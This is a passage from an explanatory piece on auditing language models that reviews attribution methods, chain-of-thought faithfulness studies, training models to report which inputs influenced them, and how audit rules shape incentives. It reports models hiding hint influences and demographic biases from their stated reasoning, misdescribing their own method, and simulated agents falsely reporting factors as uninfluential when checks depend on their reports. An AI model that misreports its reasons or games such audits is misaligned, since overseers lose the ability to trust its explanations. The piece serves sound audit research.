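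The method also starts from bad completions, so the auditor must already have seen the misbehaviour. It could help explain why a model favours one government, but only after somebody has found a prompt that makes it do so. AuditBench tests the earlier step of finding the misbehaviour.

### Which earlier limits apply to internal features

The formula has the same weaknesses here as in the search for circuits. A latent at its average level scores zero even if the model depends on it heavily, and the gradient can miss the effect of a larger change. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also suggest integrated gradients as one remedy for the second problem.

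Twin features also have a counterpart, which is two latents with nearly the same direction. Because the formula scores directions, it gives both latents nearly the same score, whichever one the autoencoder would report as active. If their labels differ, the auditor can choose between two descriptions of one contribution. Steering doesn't help the auditor choose, because strengthening either latent changes the model in almost the same way.

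Steering also creates artificial internal states, much as perturbation explainers create artificial applicants. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore compare each effect with the typical effect of steering a random latent. This rules out the possibility that any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect, but the model may still behave differently in states it reaches without steering.

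The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers methods that obey the sum rule. The scores of 2 million overlapping latents don't add up to the change in the output, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. The ranking theorem of Caraker and colleagues matters only if the developer retrains the model and wants to reuse the old list of latents.

Access to a model's internals removes one earlier obstacle. No test on real applicants can distinguish model A = x1 from model B = x2, but anyone who can read the two formulas can tell them apart. In principle, an auditor could distinguish two language models this way even if they behaved identically in every test. In practice, nobody can read a language model's weights like a formula, and several different circuits may explain the same behaviour. Santos-Grueiro points out that the auditor would also have to show that the internal feature they relied on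 goes with good behaviour everywhere, not just under test conditions.

### The model's own account of its reasons

A language model can also describe its reasons in words. A statement such as "I relied on the user's suggestion" is an attribution because it is a claim about which part of the input affected the answer. The auditor can test it by changing that part and checking whether the answer changes.

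*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of the 41,832 runs. Depending on the model, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases.

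The rates depend on how acknowledgements are classified, and three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young infers that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. This inference may be too strong, because a keyword search can also count passages that mention the hint and dismiss it, and final answers have less room for such remarks.

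A model's written account of its reasoning can also be wrong about the method it used. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Attribution graphs indicated that the model combined a memorised pattern, roughly "something near 36 plus something near 60", with features that calculate the sum. When asked how it had added the numbers, the model described the school method of adding digits and carrying the one. The comparison assumes that the attribution graphs are right, which an auditor would need to confirm with a direct test.

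Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought needs additional checks before anyone treats it as an explanation. In their sample of 1,000 papers that use chains of thought, about 22% relied on them as explanations for their central claims. They also report that other researchers caution that hint tests can overstate the problem, because a chain of thought may leave out an influence and still correctly describe many of the steps that led to the answer.

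Unmentioned influences also affect realistic decisions, not just tests with artificial hints. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) changed details such as names in job applications and checked both the decision and the written reasoning. In hiring, five of seven models showed gender bias that their reasoning didn't mention, always in favour of women, and five showed bias associated with Black-sounding names. Because the reasoning left identity out, a reader would probably get the impression that it was irrelevant, although the reasoning didn't say so.

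The effects were small (3–5%), which makes them hard to detect from individual explanations. Suppose changing the name reverses the decision for 4 applicants in 100. A statement that gender played no part passes the test for the other 96, even though the model is biased. The auditor has to change the names in many applications and compare the decisions, rather than rely on the explanations for a sample of applicants.

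### Training a model to report what mattered

A useful report mentions an influence when it mattered and leaves it out when it didn't. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested both. Suppose a user suggests that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model agrees. The researchers ask the same question four more times without the suggestion. They count the suggestion as influential if the model says "Sydney" at most once, and as not influential if it says "Sydney" three or four times. If it says "Sydney" twice, they drop the case.

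The score for these reports is balanced accuracy, the average of how often the model credits influential suggestions and how often it correctly leaves out the others. Guessing gives 0.50, and so does always or never crediting the user. Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, and nine of them credited only 1–31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of the influential suggestions but also 65% of the others, so its score is (0.71 + 0.35)/2 = 0.53.

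Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models on the models' own answers, changing only the final statement of what the model had relied on. They used the repeated questions to determine the correct statement. Balanced accuracy rose from as low as 0.49 to between 0.85 and 0.90.

For comparison, a rule that credits the user whenever the answer matches the suggestion scores between 0.76 and 0.89 without any information about the model, because models rarely adopt a wrong suggestion unless it influenced them. The results on answers that agreed with the suggestion are more convincing, because the rule can only score 0.50 on them. The three main trained models scored between 0.69 and 0.82 on these answers, so they had learned something about when a suggestion matters.

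The training transferred only partly to other sources of influence. A model trained only on user suggestions became worse at reporting the influence of tool outputs, with its score falling from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on four kinds of source also improved reports about some other kinds, but barely improved reports about notes in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model that accurately reports users' influence will also accurately report the influence of its developer's instructions.

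Training a model to acknowledge influence in its chain of thought didn't fix its final answer. The model scored 0.74 in the chain of thought and 0.50 in the statement that users see. An auditor has to test whichever text the provider offers as the explanation.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) trains the reports differently, rewarding an explanation for mentioning a factor if it changed the decision and for omitting it if it didn't. Zhou and colleagues tried the same reward and got scores at chance level, but they left out parts of the original method and draw no conclusion about that method.

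Any such training can also change the behaviour that the reports describe. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trains a model to predict how its answer would change without a given cue, using examples from the model before training, and then checks whether the predictions fit the model's behaviour before or after training. An auditor needs them to fit the behaviour after training, for the same reason that a certificate for one credit model doesn't cover its replacement.

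### Choosing which reports to check

Checking every factor in every explanation takes many runs, so an auditor may want to check only the factors that the model reports as important. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, show why this is a mistake if the model's reports affect its reward. They ask a model to score the influence of each factor from 0 to 1, then replace some of the factors and measure how often the answer changes. The expected penalty for one factor is

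(probability of a check) × [ (reported influence − true influence)² + noise ]

The noise arises because the auditor estimates the true influence from a few replacements. Suppose a factor changes the answer half the time and the auditor tries three replacements. The noise is then 0.5 × 0.5/3 = 0.083. If the auditor has a 20% chance of checking the factor regardless of its reported score, the average penalty is 0.2 × 0.083 = 0.017 for an honest score of 0.5 and 0.2 × (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.067 for a false score of 0, so the honest report is better. But if the auditor never checks factors with a reported score of 0, the false report receives no penalty.

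One simulation used an agent that always chose the best report. When factors were checked in proportion to their reported importance, the agent falsely reported 36.9% of them as having no influence. Choosing the checks independently of the reports removed the incentive to misreport. Choosing 10% of the checks this way made about 98% of the reports truthful.

When Zhang and colleagues showed real language models the expected reward for each report, the models almost always followed the same incentives. They adapted much less when they had to work out the rewards themselves. The danger is therefore probably greater if a developer trains a model on the results of such checks than if an auditor only questions a finished model.

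The models' reasoning didn't mention gender or race, so checking only the reported factors would have missed the hiring biases, even without any incentive to hide a factor. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving more of the reserved checks to factors known to be critical for safety or often under-reported. For a model that screens job applicants, the auditor could reserve these checks for names and other signs of identity, and run them on every batch of applications regardless of the model's explanations.
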